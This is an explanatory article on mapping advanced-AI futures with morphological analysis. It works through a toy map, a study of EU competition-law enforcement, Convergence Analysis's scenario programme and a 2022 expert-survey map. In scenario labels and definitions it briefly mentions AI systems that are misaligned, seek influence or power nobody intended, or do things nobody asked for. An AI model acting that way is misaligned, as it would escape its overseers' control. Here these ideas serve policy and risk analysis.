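# Morphological Maps of Advanced AI Futures

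## How a morphological map of AI futures is built

Analysts use general morphological analysis to lay out all the forms a complicated problem could take when too much depends on human choices to model the problem with equations. They break the problem into a few uncertain features, list the states each feature could be in, and combine those states in every possible way. Then they remove the combinations whose states could not occur together and study the rest. Since 2021, several groups have applied this method, or something close to it, to advanced artificial intelligence. The result is a morphological map, which is a set of possible AI futures that each combine the states of the same few features differently.

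The Swiss-American astrophysicist Fritz Zwicky developed the method at the California Institute of Technology. *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) dates this to the late 1940s, while *On a Morphology of Contact Scenario Space* (Voros, 2017) dates the method's beginnings to the 1930s. It reached government mainly through defence. According to *Developing Scenario Laboratories with Computer-Aided Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2009), Sweden's defence research agency began computerising it in the mid-1990s. Norway's defence planners used it to sort the threats their forces should prepare for.

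### Five parameters, 32 configurations

A parameter is one uncertain feature of the future, and a value is one of the states it can take. A configuration has exactly one value for every parameter. A toy map of AI futures might have five parameters with two values each:

| Parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Takeoff | gradual or sudden |
| Leading developers | one or several |
| Alignment | works or fails |
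| Weights of the best models | open or closed |
| Binding international agreement | yes or no |

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US research organisation RAND, describes its speed as the time between human-level and substantially superhuman systems. Here, a takeoff of under two years counts as sudden. Alignment is success in making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and an open-weight model has weights that anyone can download and run. The world is multipolar when several developers or states have comparable AI capabilities, while "one" leading developer means that nobody else has capabilities close to that developer's. The agreement in the last row is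 a treaty that limits who may build or run the most capable systems.

The values of a parameter should cover every case and overlap as little as possible. This is easy with two values, but the result is crude. If alignment has only two values, for example, the analyst has to pick one of them for a future in which alignment mostly works but occasionally fails badly.

The number of configurations is the product of the number of values for each parameter, here 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32. The UK government narrowed down the same number of combinations for its AI 2030 scenarios. An analyst can read 32 configurations one by one, but larger maps have too many for this. In an example from Ritchey's *General Morphological Analysis* (2022), seven parameters with six values each give 279,936.

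### Checking pairs instead of whole futures

Analysts get around this by judging pairs of values. If two values cannot hold in the same future, analysts remove every configuration that contains both. This step is called the consistency check, or formally a cross-consistency assessment.

N parameters form ½N(N−1) pairs, so five parameters form 10. Each pair in the toy map has 2 × 2 = 4 cells, one for each combination of values, so there are 40 cells to check. That is slightly more work than checking all 32 configurations directly. Checking pairs becomes the shorter method at six parameters. The right-hand columns below come from Ritchey's *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (2015), the fullest account of the procedure.

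| Parameters | Pairs of parameters | Cells, two values each | Configurations, two values each | Cells, four values each | Configurations, four values each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 40 | 32 | 160 | 1,024 |
| 6 | 15 | 60 | 64 | 240 | 4,096 |
| 7 | 21 | 84 | 128 | 336 | 16,384 |
| 9 | 36 | 144 | 512 | 576 | 262,144 |

Each new two-valued parameter doubles the number of configurations, while the number of cells grows only with the square of the number of parameters.

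A facilitator takes a group of experts through the cells. For each pair of parameters, the group first asks whether the two directly constrain each other. If not, it leaves the whole block blank. Otherwise, it goes cell by cell and judges whether the two values can coexist, without having to settle which causes which. Ritchey uses three marks, for pairs that fit well, pairs that are possible but doubtful, and pairs that are impossible. The group writes down its reason for each mark immediately, because outsiders will later want to know why a given future is missing and the participants will have forgotten. The first pass often fails because people discover that they meant different things by the same word, so they go back and redefine the parameters.

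### The grounds for striking out a pair

Ritchey distinguishes three reasons for calling a pair impossible.

Two values are logically contradictory when their meanings alone make them incompatible. In a study of Sweden's bomb shelter programme, building shelters only in the largest cities contradicted giving everyone in Sweden the same quality of shelter. Such contradictions usually make up a small share of the exclusions in a map.

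An empirical implausibility is a pair that is impossible or very unlikely, as far as we know, because of the laws of nature, the state of technology or a shortage of resources. In a study for a Japanese disaster research centre that crossed types of hazard with types of protection, the group marked "earthquake" and "prevent it from happening" as incompatible. Every judgement of this kind should be qualified with "at present".

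The third ground for excluding a pair is conflict with a norm or purpose. The pair could occur, but the people making the map regard it as bad practice or wrong. Swedish fire chiefs, for example, ruled out supplying expensive chemical-accident equipment to crews without the training to use it, although nothing prevents a government from doing so. Such exclusions make sense in a map of policies to choose from, but in a map of what might happen they can remove a future just because it is unwelcome. Ritchey accepts normative exclusions only if they are made with care and clearly labelled.

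### From 32 to 20 to 14

The toy map needs three exclusions.

The first is open weights with a single leading developer. If anyone can download and run the best model, the leader's rivals have it too, and nobody is far ahead. The pair is therefore close to a logical contradiction under the definition of "one" above. Under a looser definition the two would be compatible, since a company could publish its best model and stay ahead by owning most of the chips needed to run it at scale. Eight of the 32 configurations contain the pair, and removing them leaves 24.

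The second pair ruled out is open weights with a binding agreement. A treaty that limits who may run the most capable systems has little effect once copies are on private machines around the world. The reason for this exclusion is empirical and depends on the treaty's purpose, since open weights would be compatible with a treaty that required every developer to publish its models. This pair also appears in eight configurations, but four of them also have a single leader and were already removed. Removing the other four leaves 20.

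The third exclusion is sudden takeoff with several leading developers. Eight configurations contain this combination, but the second exclusion already removed two of them, so the third removes six more and leaves 14.

This last exclusion assumes that a lead in AI development grows over time. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) attributes this reasoning to people who expect the first developer of superintelligence to dominate all others. In their view, AI systems will eventually do most AI research. The pace of progress will then depend on how good the best available systems are at research, so whoever has the better system will also improve faster. The gap will widen at a growing rate, and even a small lead will become impossible to close. If that is right, only one contender will remain after a sudden takeoff, even if there were several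 at the start.

Many people think this is wrong. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up with it, partly because a follower can use the leader's models, so a large lead may be hard to establish. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models three laboratories in a network where AI speeds up AI research. The leading laboratory is exactly at the threshold where its own improvement would sustain itself, and the other two are below it, so the feedback runs between organisations as well as inside them. The model's strategic settings are illustrative, and it does not estimate how likely such a world is. But a consistency check only tests whether two things can occur together, and a worked model in which several laboratories share research feedback is some evidence that they can.

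The boundaries between values also matter. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a scenario, borrowed from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in which takeoff lasts 18 months and a follower trails the leader by six. That takeoff is sudden under the two-year definition. It is harder to say whether the world has one leader or two, because six months is a short lag in most industries but a third of the entire takeoff here, so two analysts could agree on every fact about the scenario and still mark the cell differently.

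On this evidence the pair should get the middle mark, possible but doubtful. *Visualizing General Morphological Analysis via Multidimensional Scaling* (Kempf, 2015) describes software that lets users switch configurations with that mark on and off, so a reader could see the map with and without them. Excluding the pair outright would build the disputed view into the rest of the analysis. Before the exclusion, 10 of the 20 surviving configurations have a sudden takeoff. After it, 4 of 14 do, and all four have a single leader and closed weights. A ministry that planned only from those 14 would have no plan for a sudden takeoff among rivals.

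Real maps have the same weakness. Johansen's *Scenario modelling with morphological analysis* describes how Norwegian defence planners crossed four parameters (actor, goal, method and means) to get 768 configurations, then cut them to 12. One combination they ruled out was a state taking military control of the whole of Norway, because only Russia seemed a possible candidate and they judged that it lacked the capacity then and for the foreseeable future. They also held that overthrowing the Norwegian government would require control of the whole territory, so they lost every configuration with regime change as the goal. Johansen recommends changing individual judgements to see how the result changes. In the toy map, the total rises from 14 to 18 if open weights with a single leader is restored, to 16 if open weights with an agreement is restored, or to 20 if sudden takeoff with several leaders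 is restored, so this last exclusion, the most disputed, has the largest effect.

### What the 14 survivors look like

The toy map rules out every future that combines open weights with sudden takeoff, although no one excluded that pair directly. Open weights require several leaders, and several leaders require a gradual takeoff, so open weights require a gradual takeoff. Ritchey warns against marking an indirect conflict like this as a direct one. Here the extra mark would do no harm at first. But if the analyst later lifted the exclusion between sudden takeoff and several leaders, the extra mark would still keep two configurations out, and she would get 18 futures back instead of 20.

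The survivors fall into four groups:

| Takeoff | Leading developers | Weights | Agreement | Alignment | Configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gradual | several | open | no | works or fails | 2 |
| gradual | several | closed | yes or no | works or fails | 4 |
| gradual | one | closed | yes or no | works or fails | 4 |
| sudden | one | closed | yes or no | works or fails | 4 |

The last step turns configurations, or groups of them, into scenarios, which are stories about the future that a reader can picture. The Norwegian planners merged their 12 configurations into six classes, from strategic attack down to peacetime military operations. An analyst with the toy map might write one story per group, or split each group by alignment and write eight stories. The first group with failed alignment could become a story in which capable models spread slowly among many actors, no treaty restrains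 them, and developers keep finding their systems doing things nobody asked for.

Seven of the 14 surviving combinations have successful alignment and seven don't, because none of the three exclusions involves alignment. The toy map therefore can't be used to judge whether alignment is more likely to work in one kind of future than another. Someone who believed that a sudden takeoff leaves no time to correct mistakes could also exclude combinations of sudden takeoff and successful alignment. This would reduce the total to 12, but it would rest on another contestable empirical claim.

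Fourteen out of 32 configurations is a lot to keep. In most maps between 1 and 10 per cent survive, according to Ritchey, but maps of the distant future often keep far more, because few people can say with confidence what will be impossible decades from now. Voros, who mapped the ways humanity might discover extraterrestrial life, excluded nothing in advance because he thought too little was known about how the parameters relate. AI futures are somewhere between Norwegian defence and extraterrestrial contact in how much is known, so mapmakers have to choose how readily to exclude configurations.

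Checking values only in pairs can also miss an impossible future, because three values can conflict even when any two of them are compatible. Kempf's example is a holiday of more than a week in an all-inclusive hotel for under €500. Checking every triple would catch such conflicts, but the number of triples grows quickly, so Kempf suggests checking only the sets of three parameters where a conflict looks likely.

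### Other ways of writing about the future

The most common alternative is the two-by-two grid. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes how a workshop picks the two drivers it considers most uncertain and crosses them to get four themes for stories. A grid is in effect a morphological map with two parameters. Crossing takeoff with the number of leading developers would give four AI futures that fit on a slide, but it would leave alignment, open weights and the treaty unspecified. Each story's writer would decide those by taste, and a reader could not tell which differences between the stories came from the grid and which from the writer.

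*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, is a single detailed narrative rather than a map. It follows one path from existing systems through automated AI research to rapid gains in capability. Sarma and colleagues call it the most detailed public statement of the view that scaling up current methods will soon produce human-level AI. Unlike a morphological map, a narrative gives an order of events. Abdelwahed and colleagues point out that morphological analysis produces end states without explaining how the world reaches them. The toy map, for example, records the same "yes" for a treaty signed before takeoff and one signed in a panic halfway through. But a narrative covers only one path, and each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true.

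In a probability tree, the analyst puts the questions in order and gives each answer a probability that depends on the answers before it. A full tree for the five toy parameters needs 31 such numbers and yields a probability for each of the 32 outcomes. An exclusion corresponds to a branch with probability zero. A morphological map needs only a yes or no on each pair of answers, and the questions need no order, but it doesn't yield probabilities. Four of the 14 surviving configurations contain a sudden takeoff, but that doesn't make its probability 4/14, because the configurations are not equally likely.

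## Testing a policy against single parameters or against combinations: Hua and Belfield, and Convergence Analysis

A policymaker with a map of futures still has to ask how a given policy would fare in each of them. An analyst can work through all 14 configurations in the toy map, but with several hundred she needs a shortcut. The obvious one is to vary one parameter at a time and hold the others fixed. Hua and Belfield (2023) did this in *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under AI Development Scenarios* to examine whether the European Union could keep enforcing its competition law as AI becomes far more capable.

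They picked five parameters for their bearing on that question. Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a think tank that works on existential risk from AI, later counted the values:

| Parameter | What it describes | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Key inputs | whether algorithms, computing power or data matter most for progress | 3 |
| Speed of development | how long AI takes to get from one benchmark to the next | 3 |
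| Capability | the tasks that AI systems can do | 3 |
| Number of actors | how many companies or states have AI of comparable capability | 3 |
| Nature and relationship of actors | companies or states, competing or cooperating | 6 |

That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 6 = 486 configurations. Katzke thought judging a policy in all of them would be a herculean task, and Hua and Belfield didn't try. Judging the policy against one parameter's values at a time takes only 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 6 = 18 judgements. A consistency check would have taken 126, one for each pair of values from different parameters, and would also have exposed some double counting. If only one actor is at the frontier, there is no relationship between frontier actors to call competitive or cooperative, so some of the 486 configurations describe the same future.

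### How each parameter affects enforcement

Before their full paper came out, Hua and Belfield set out its findings in a short Verfassungsblog essay, *Effective Enforceability of EU Competition Law Under Different AI Development Scenarios* (2022). They consider enforcement effective if four conditions hold: the conduct falls within the law's jurisdiction; courts apply the law as legislators intended; regulators have the independence, resources and expertise to detect a breach and win a case; and the remedy addresses the harm.

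Hua and Belfield expect enforcement to weaken as AI becomes more capable, all else being equal. A company with very advanced AI could use it to hide a cartel or disguise its market power. The company could also become very rich, which might provoke closer scrutiny or, if the wealth built up less visibly, let it capture its regulators.

Faster development also weakens enforcement. By the time a regulator wins its case, competitors may have left the market and the offender may have earned enough to make the fine worth paying. This is partly because EU competition law applies after a firm has misbehaved, whereas the Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes rules in advance on the core services of designated "gatekeeper" platforms, as the DMA High-Level Group's *Joint paper on AI* (2026) explains. Hua and Belfield's finding on speed may therefore not apply to the DMA.

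Computing power is the easiest input for regulators to work with, because they can measure how much a company has and order it to sell or share some. But skilled staff can leave, and data protection rules make it harder to hand over data. The essay also considered whether advanced AI takes the form of one goal-directed agent or a collection of separate services, a sixth parameter that isn't among the five Katzke counted in the 2023 paper. Hua and Belfield thought that services would be easier to monitor, and that a company selling them would be easier to break up.

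If a single developer dominates, the regulator can more easily prove market power, but the concentration of wealth and power in one organisation could make enforcement harder. The type of actor also affects enforcement. A private company clearly falls under competition law, while a state or state-linked developer may be able to claim sovereign immunity, except for commercial acts.

Verfassungsblog's essay concludes that enforcement remains strong in many scenarios and that competition law will probably keep shaping how AI develops. Enforcement since then has tested only part of this conclusion. According to *Antitrust enforcement in the age of AI*, published by the law firm Linklaters in July 2026, authorities reviewed multiple AI partnerships under UK and EU merger rules and cleared all of them unconditionally. The reviews helped clarify how merger rules may apply to such deals, but they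 did not test remedies such as requiring a company to give up computing power.

### What "many scenarios" leaves out

Judging parameters separately can't support a claim about many scenarios, because each scenario is a combination of parameter values. Suppose enforcement holds up at two of the three values of each of the first four parameters, and at three of the six values of the last. Each parameter looks reassuring on its own, but if enforcement needs a favourable value on all five, it survives in only 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 48 of the 486 configurations, or about one in ten. These numbers are invented, but the worry is real, because Hua and Belfield's four conditions must all hold at once. For example, if a state developer is immune from the law, it makes no difference that regulators could easily have measured its computing power.

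Testing parameters one at a time can also make a policy look weaker than it is. Slow development might give a regulator enough time to uncover a cartel that a very capable system had helped to hide, so an unfavourable value on one parameter need not make the policy fail. An analyst has to look at combinations to tell whether the weaknesses add up or cancel out.

Saying that one value of a parameter is better than another, "all else being equal", also assumes that it is better under every setting of the other four parameters, or at least under the ones that matter. For a three-valued parameter, there are 162 such settings, because each value appears in 162 of the 486 configurations. The assumption is plausible for speed, since it is hard to think of a future in which faster change helps a regulator who acts after the fact. It is much less plausible for the number of actors. A single dominant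 developer is an easy target for a competition case if AI is moderately capable, but if AI is extremely capable, that developer might be able to capture or outmanoeuvre the regulator, and several rivals of similar strength could be easier to police.

### Katzke's grid

Katzke made the general argument in *Scenario Planning for AI X-risk* (February 2024), using a grid of two parameters. The columns are the economist Anton Korinek's three possible timelines for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. The rows are the AI company Anthropic's optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases for how hard it is to make AI safe.

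| Alignment | Business as usual | AGI in about 20 years | AGI in about 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (optimistic) | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
| Intermediate | Scenario 4 | Scenario 5 | Scenario 6 |
| Hard (pessimistic) | Scenario 7 | Scenario 8 | Scenario 9 |

Someone worried about AI risk might prefer AGI to arrive in 20 years rather than 5, and alignment to be easy rather than hard. But scenario 2 isn't necessarily better than scenario 3. If alignment is easy, AGI may do more good than harm, in which case waiting another 15 years postpones the benefits. If alignment is hard, those 15 years could give researchers the time they need to solve it. Katzke offered this as a hypothetical example of a combination effect, without claiming that an early arrival would be better.

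Some made-up numbers show how the reversal works. Let a good outcome be worth 100 if it comes in 5 years and 90 if it comes in 20, and let a catastrophe be worth 0. With easy alignment, suppose the chance of a good outcome is 98 per cent on the short timeline and 99 per cent on the long one. With hard alignment, suppose it is 10 per cent and 50 per cent. The expected values are then:

| Alignment | AGI in 5 years | AGI in 20 years |
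|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98 | 89 |
| Hard | 10 | 45 |

An analyst who looked only at timelines would have to average over the rows, knowingly or not. If she thought easy and hard alignment equally likely, she would get 54 for the early arrival and 67 for the late one, and conclude that later is better. But if she put the chance of easy alignment above about 80 per cent, the early arrival would score higher. Her conclusion about timelines therefore depends partly on an assumption about alignment.

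A consistency check wouldn't reveal this, because all nine scenarios in the grid are coherent. Katzke argues that the effect of one value can depend on another.

### When one parameter at a time is enough

Katzke allowed that a few scenarios may be enough when planning for one organisation or when a policy covers one domain, and gave Hua and Belfield's paper as an example of the latter. This is only partly convincing, because although a narrow question reduces the number of parameters that matter, the number of developers can still help enforcement in one future and hurt it in another.

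It matters more whether a parameter's effect keeps the same direction whatever the other parameters' values are. If it does, the single-parameter finding is safe to act on, even if the size of the effect varies a lot. The EU could shorten its competition proceedings based on the finding about speed without knowing how many developers there will be. Separate findings would not be enough to decide whether to block a merger that leaves one AI company in the lead, because the answer may depend on how capable the systems are and how fast they are improving.

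Analysts can find the problem cases without going through all 486 configurations. Crossing capability with the number of actors gives nine cells, which a small group could discuss in an afternoon. Kempf advises checking triples of parameters only where a contradiction looks likely, and the same advice applies to reversals.

This works when there are few parameters. Katzke puts the limit for straightforward reasoning at four to six, depending on how many values each has. Beyond that, an analyst can use a computer to group configurations, as in the 2022 expert-survey map, although Katzke trusted that map's scenarios only as far as the forecasts behind them. An analyst can also diagram how the parameters influence one another. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, by Sam Clarke and colleagues, does this for 26 parameters that affect the chance of an existential catastrophe, each with its own sub-parameters.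 The analyst can then represent a strategy as a change to one part of the diagram and trace its effects from there. Katzke considered this approach fragile because a simple diagram of causes is unlikely to capture events that are both complex and unprecedented.

### The plan for AI Clarity

Katzke's post was part of AI Clarity, a programme that Convergence Analysis set out in a research agenda in April 2024. Convergence Analysis proposed the programme because forecasting had given little guidance. In a tournament on existential risks, experienced forecasters and subject experts had debated for months without their estimates of the danger from AI converging. AI Clarity would instead prepare for several futures at once, especially those in which transformative AI (AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution) arrives within about ten years.

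Under the agenda, researchers would first collect scenarios that others had proposed, select the parameters on which they differed, and combine those parameters to generate more scenarios. They would then collect strategies for AI safety and governance, test each one across the scenarios, and recommend those that best reduced existential risk across all the plausible scenarios. This is close to general morphological analysis followed by a policy test, although the agenda didn't specify a pairwise consistency check.

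### Theories of victory

To test strategies, Convergence Analysis borrowed the idea of a "theory of victory" from military planning as its standard of success. *AI Governance Needs a Theory of Victory* (June 2024) defines this as an end state in which existential risk from AI is negligible, plus a strategy for reaching it. The post argues that aiming at one good end state is easier than avoiding many separate disasters, and that it reduces the chance that a measure against one threat makes another worse.

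According to the post, the end state must have an expected time to failure of several hundred or several thousand years. If the yearly risk is constant, the expected time is one divided by that risk. A risk of 1 per cent a year therefore gives only a century, and the chance of catastrophe within that century is 63 per cent. A thousand years would require a risk of 0.1 per cent a year. The end state must also leave humanity free to change course later, which rules out a secure dictatorship. Nuclear deterrence fails the standard because it works only as long as governments with nuclear weapons behave rationally.

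The strategy has to be plausible and tell people what to do. Hoping for an unforeseen technical barrier does not count. The whole theory should also be robust, meaning that it meets these criteria in every plausible combination of parameters. No single plan is likely to do that, so Convergence expected a robust theory to be a set of conditional plans, with a different strategy for each scenario.

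The post discusses three candidates:

- An international moratorium would stop AI development beyond some threshold. It would give security for as long as it held, but it would need unprecedented coordination and control over computing power.
- An "AI leviathan", a single well-controlled AI system or an agency equipped with one, would enforce security on everyone else. This depends on solving the control problem first, and a mistake in the design might be permanent.
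- Defensive acceleration would speed up protective technologies so that they stay ahead of dangerous ones. Companies have weak incentives to do this, and it is often hard to know in advance whether a technology will favour attack or defence.

Convergence didn't choose between the plans or test them against a common set of scenarios, but its discussion shows where each would do poorly. The leviathan, for instance, is a reasonable plan only in futures where alignment works, so it can't be robust on its own.

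### What the programme published

According to Convergence Analysis' *Convergence 2024 Impact Review* (March 2025), its AI Clarity programme produced 10 articles and reports in 2024, totalling over 170 pages. Besides the posts on method and on theories of victory, they include two pieces on when transformative AI might arrive and a study of how ready the US government was for an AI emergency. Another article describes four scenarios that differ in whether AI systems become agents and seek power by default. The programme also set up a network of more than 30 scenario researchers and ran a conference, Threshold 2030, at which 25 economists, policy experts and forecasters worked through the economic effects of three possible trajectories for AI.

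The review lists no map that combines a larger set of parameters. The outputs either follow one or two uncertainties or discuss methods and strategies in general terms. Early in 2025 Convergence added a 171-page report on seven paths to transformative AI by 2035, but they all lead to one outcome and don't vary the state of alignment, governance and competition around it. The nine-person organisation then made the economics of AGI its largest project and kept the scenario network going. As far as its own record shows, it never generated scenarios from combinations on the scale that the agenda suggested.

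The nearest thing to a map is *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (December 2024), which came out of a collaboration with Sammy Martin of Polaris Ventures. It compares three strategies across two parameters. Cooperative development relies on regulation and shared defensive technology, with several developers. Under strategic advantage, the United States or a group of allies takes control of its AI companies and races to get ahead. The third strategy is a global moratorium. Grouped into three bands for each parameter, the stated preferences look roughly like this:

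| Alignment | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: current techniques suffice | strategic advantage, or a moratorium if time is extremely short | cooperative development | cooperative development |
| Moderate: experimental techniques suffice | strategic advantage or moratorium | cooperative development with stronger oversight, or strategic advantage | cooperative development |
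| Hard: new approaches needed, or impossible | moratorium | moratorium, especially under 10 years | cooperative development |

The two parameters here interact in the way Katzke described. The difficulty of alignment doesn't affect the preferred strategy with more than 20 years to go, but it can determine whether to race or stop with less than five, so neither parameter alone is a good basis for choosing a strategy.

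Two more parameters, takeoff speed and the balance between attack and defence, enter only through their assumed correlation with the main ones. A longer timeline is assumed to imply a slower takeoff, and harder alignment a greater advantage for attackers. This keeps the grid small, but it excludes some coherent futures without an argument that they are impossible. For example, AI progress could stall for 20 years and then jump after a breakthrough. The grid lists cooperative development as the recommended strategy for any timeline that long, even though the *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* considers that strategy riskier in a fast takeoff. The paper also includes nine other questions, such as whether rival states would negotiate in good faith and how quickly the technology would spread. Treating them as yes-or-no parameters would split each of the grid's nine cells into 512.

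The advice depends on which cell a government is in, but the government would have to choose before it knew, and some choices are hard to undo. A government can move from cooperative development to a moratorium by gradually tightening controls, whereas a country that has started a race will struggle to persuade its rivals to cooperate. This is a reason to start with cooperative development when in doubt, as the analysis recommends, provided there is time to switch.

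A government that is unsure about alignment also can't simply pick the strategy for the most likely row. With less than five years left and a 70 per cent chance of easy alignment, that strategy would be strategic advantage, but the other 30 per cent might include a catastrophe bad enough to make it the wrong choice. A moratorium is risky too, because a partial one could slow the most careful developers and let the rest catch up. To weigh these risks, the government would need to estimate how likely each strategy is to succeed once adopted. The grid doesn't include such estimates, because it assumes that all three strategies are feasible and that the reader has no prior preference among them.

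## The 2022 expert-survey map by Kilian, Ventura and Bailey

Convergence's governance grid has two parameters and gives no likelihoods. Two years before that grid, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) built a much larger map in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* and had experts rate every value on it. All three worked at the National Intelligence University, which teaches staff of the US intelligence agencies. They posted a first version in November 2022, and the journal *Futures* published the paper in August 2023.

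Their procedure has five steps:

1. Collect expert ratings and lay out all the values along both sides of a matrix.
2. Run a consistency check on the pairs, and average the ratings of the two values in each pair that remains.
3. Treat the values as a network and look for groups with strong links.
4. Sort the pairs into clusters with similar scores.
5. Write a scenario for each cluster.

The second step seems to have removed hardly anything, and that affects everything after it.

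### Fourteen parameters and their scores

Six of the parameters describe the technology, three describe the competition and dangers around it, and five describe who develops and controls it. The table lists each value followed by its average impact and average likelihood, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Parameter | Values (impact / likelihood) |
|---|---|
| Capability | stays near the 2022 level (0.41 / 0.27); moderate (0.47 / 0.62); ecology of interacting systems (0.32 / 0.66); AGI (0.74 / 0.51) |
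| Diffusion | decentralised (0.40 / 0.49); multipolar (0.56 / 0.66); centralised (0.75 / 0.38) |
| Takeoff | slow (0.20 / 0.33); moderate and uncontrolled (0.60 / 0.55); moderate and competitive (0.50 / 0.55); fast (0.88 / 0.45) |
| Paradigm | current (0.76 / 0.50); new (0.34 / 0.60); hybrid (0.42 / 0.72) |
| Accelerant | compute overhang (0.71 / 0.56); new insight (0.30 / 0.71); embodiment or new data (0.47 / 0.54) |
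| Timeline | under 20 years (0.78 / 0.42); 20 to 40 years (0.59 / 0.66); over 40 years (0.34 / 0.43) |
| Race dynamics | cooperation (0.13 / 0.37); isolation (0.60 / 0.49); monopolisation (0.71 / 0.63); arms race (0.86 / 0.67) |
| Main risk | misuse (0.71 / 0.62); failures (0.68 / 0.74); structural (0.58 / 0.61) |
| Technical safety risk | goal misalignment (0.70 / 0.74); influence-seeking (0.84 / 0.65); inner misalignment (0.56 / 0.57) |
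| Safety techniques | current ones scale up (0.34 / 0.42); new ones needed (0.55 / 0.69); custom ones for each system (0.76 / 0.53) |
| First developer | coalition of states (0.15 / 0.38); one country (0.39 / 0.60); company or institute (0.77 / 0.70); individual (0.56 / 0.31) |
| Region | US and Western Europe (0.20 / 0.78); Asia-Pacific (0.66 / 0.54); Africa or Latin America (0.53 / 0.27) |
| International governance | weak (0.73 / 0.44); moderate (0.34 / 0.49); strong (0.15 / 0.43) |
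| Corporate governance | declining standards (0.79 / 0.39); improving (0.29 / 0.54); strong (0.12 / 0.49) |

The paradigm is the kind of machine learning that leads to advanced AI. A compute overhang is existing computing power that a new algorithm suddenly puts to much better use. Influence-seeking systems gather resources and power that nobody meant them to have. An inner-misaligned system has learned a different goal from the one its training was meant to teach. Structural risks come from AI's gradual effects on society, such as a shift in the military balance or a loss of human control over decisions.

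In this study, a higher "impact" score means more harm. Kilian's 2022 call for participants, *AI Alternative Futures*, describes a scale from the greatest benefit for stability and safety to the greatest risk. The score of 0.12 for strong corporate governance therefore means that respondents expected it to help a great deal. A value expected to have no effect would score near the middle.

Fast takeoff has the highest impact score of the 46 values (0.88) but a likelihood of only 0.45. An AI arms race scores high on both. Respondents also considered multipolar diffusion much more likely than a system confined to one laboratory or government programme (0.66 against 0.38). Kilian and colleagues took this as a sign that the field was moving away from the older view that one project would suddenly leap ahead of the rest. However, they compared their results with earlier literature, not with an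 earlier round of the same survey.

The score for fast takeoff is also hard to compare with other maps. The paper's appendix defines "fast" as a jump from human-level AI to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days, so the 18-month takeoff that counted as sudden in the toy map would be moderate here. The spreadsheet version of the survey, also titled *AI Alternative Futures*, gives "hours/days/months" instead, so respondents may not all have been rating the same thing.

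### Who answered, and what their numbers mean

Seventy-nine people rated the likelihoods and 42 rated the impacts. Kilian and colleagues approached universities, AI companies including DeepMind and OpenAI, existential-risk organisations, and analysts in defence and intelligence. They also invited readers of AI alignment forums. They asked participants to report their own expertise, and people with only basic knowledge gave much more scattered ratings than the others. Kilian's call for participants allowed them to skip any question, so some scores may rest on fewer than 79 or 42 answers.

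Kilian and colleagues used a survey instead of the usual small group in one room because they thought AI was too disputed and no single group would know enough about both the technology and its politics. This brought in more views, but without the discussion that exposes disagreements over definitions. In a comment under the call, Kilian admitted that the survey was ambiguous and that running it had been like getting "a Ph.D. on what NOT to do with surveys".

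The likelihoods can't be probabilities. The probabilities of mutually exclusive values can't add up to more than 1, but the likelihoods add up to 1.51 for the three timelines and 1.88 for the four takeoff speeds. Overlapping definitions may explain part of the excess. By the appendix's dates, for example, an arrival in 2037 counts as both under 20 years and 20 to 40 years. The instructions may explain more of it, because respondents were told to rank or score the plausibility of each value separately, and their answers didn't have to add up to 1.

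Dividing each score by the total for its parameter is a rough correction. It gives 0.28 for under 20 years, 0.44 for 20 to 40 and 0.28 for over 40, while fast takeoff drops from 0.45 to 0.24. The order of the values stays the same, so comparisons such as "multipolar was rated more likely than centralised" still hold. Kilian and colleagues sometimes went beyond such comparisons, for instance by describing arrival in 20 to 40 years as almost 70 per cent probable.

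### More pairs than there should be

Kilian and colleagues give the number of parameter values as 47, but both their results table and the survey spreadsheet list 46. Ten parameters have three values each, and the other four have four each. The paper's total of 15,116,544 configurations is 3¹⁰ × 4⁴, which also corresponds to 46 values.

The number of pairs is more puzzling, because Kilian and colleagues report 1,120 after controlling for redundant and inconsistent ones, and 46 values can form only 1,035 (46 × 45 ÷ 2). Even 47 values would form only 1,081. Of the 1,035 pairs, 54 join two values of the same parameter, such as slow and fast takeoff, so no configuration can contain them. That leaves 981 pairs for the consistency check, which should then remove some more.

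The appendix suggests an explanation. Besides the values of the 14 parameters, it defines three routes to artificial superintelligence (ASI): the internet becomes intelligent as a whole, millions of independent agents spread through connected devices, or many narrow systems merge into one. If these are treated as the values of a fifteenth parameter, they add 3 × 46 = 138 pairs, for a total of 1,119, one short of the reported number. The network results also contain entries called "ASI 2", "ASI 3" and "Distributed ASI", which belong to none of the 14 parameters.

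If this is right, the check removed only, or almost only, pairs within a single parameter. This is an inference from the counts, because Kilian and colleagues published no list of exclusions. But it fits their one example of an inconsistent pair, a duplicate in which a parameter is paired with itself. In the toy map, by comparison, three exclusions between different parameters removed 18 of the 32 configurations.

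### Why an average is no test of consistency

Each remaining pair received the average of its two values' impacts and the average of their likelihoods. In the paper's example, AGI has a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive takeoff has 0.55, so the pair's likelihood is 0.53.

The average of 0.53 can't be the probability of the pair, because two things can't happen together more often than the less likely one happens. The pair's probability is therefore at most 0.51. If the two were independent, it would be 0.51 × 0.55, or about 0.28. If they tended to exclude each other, it could be as low as 0.06, the minimum for these two probabilities. The average is 0.53 in all of these cases, so it doesn't show how the two values are related.

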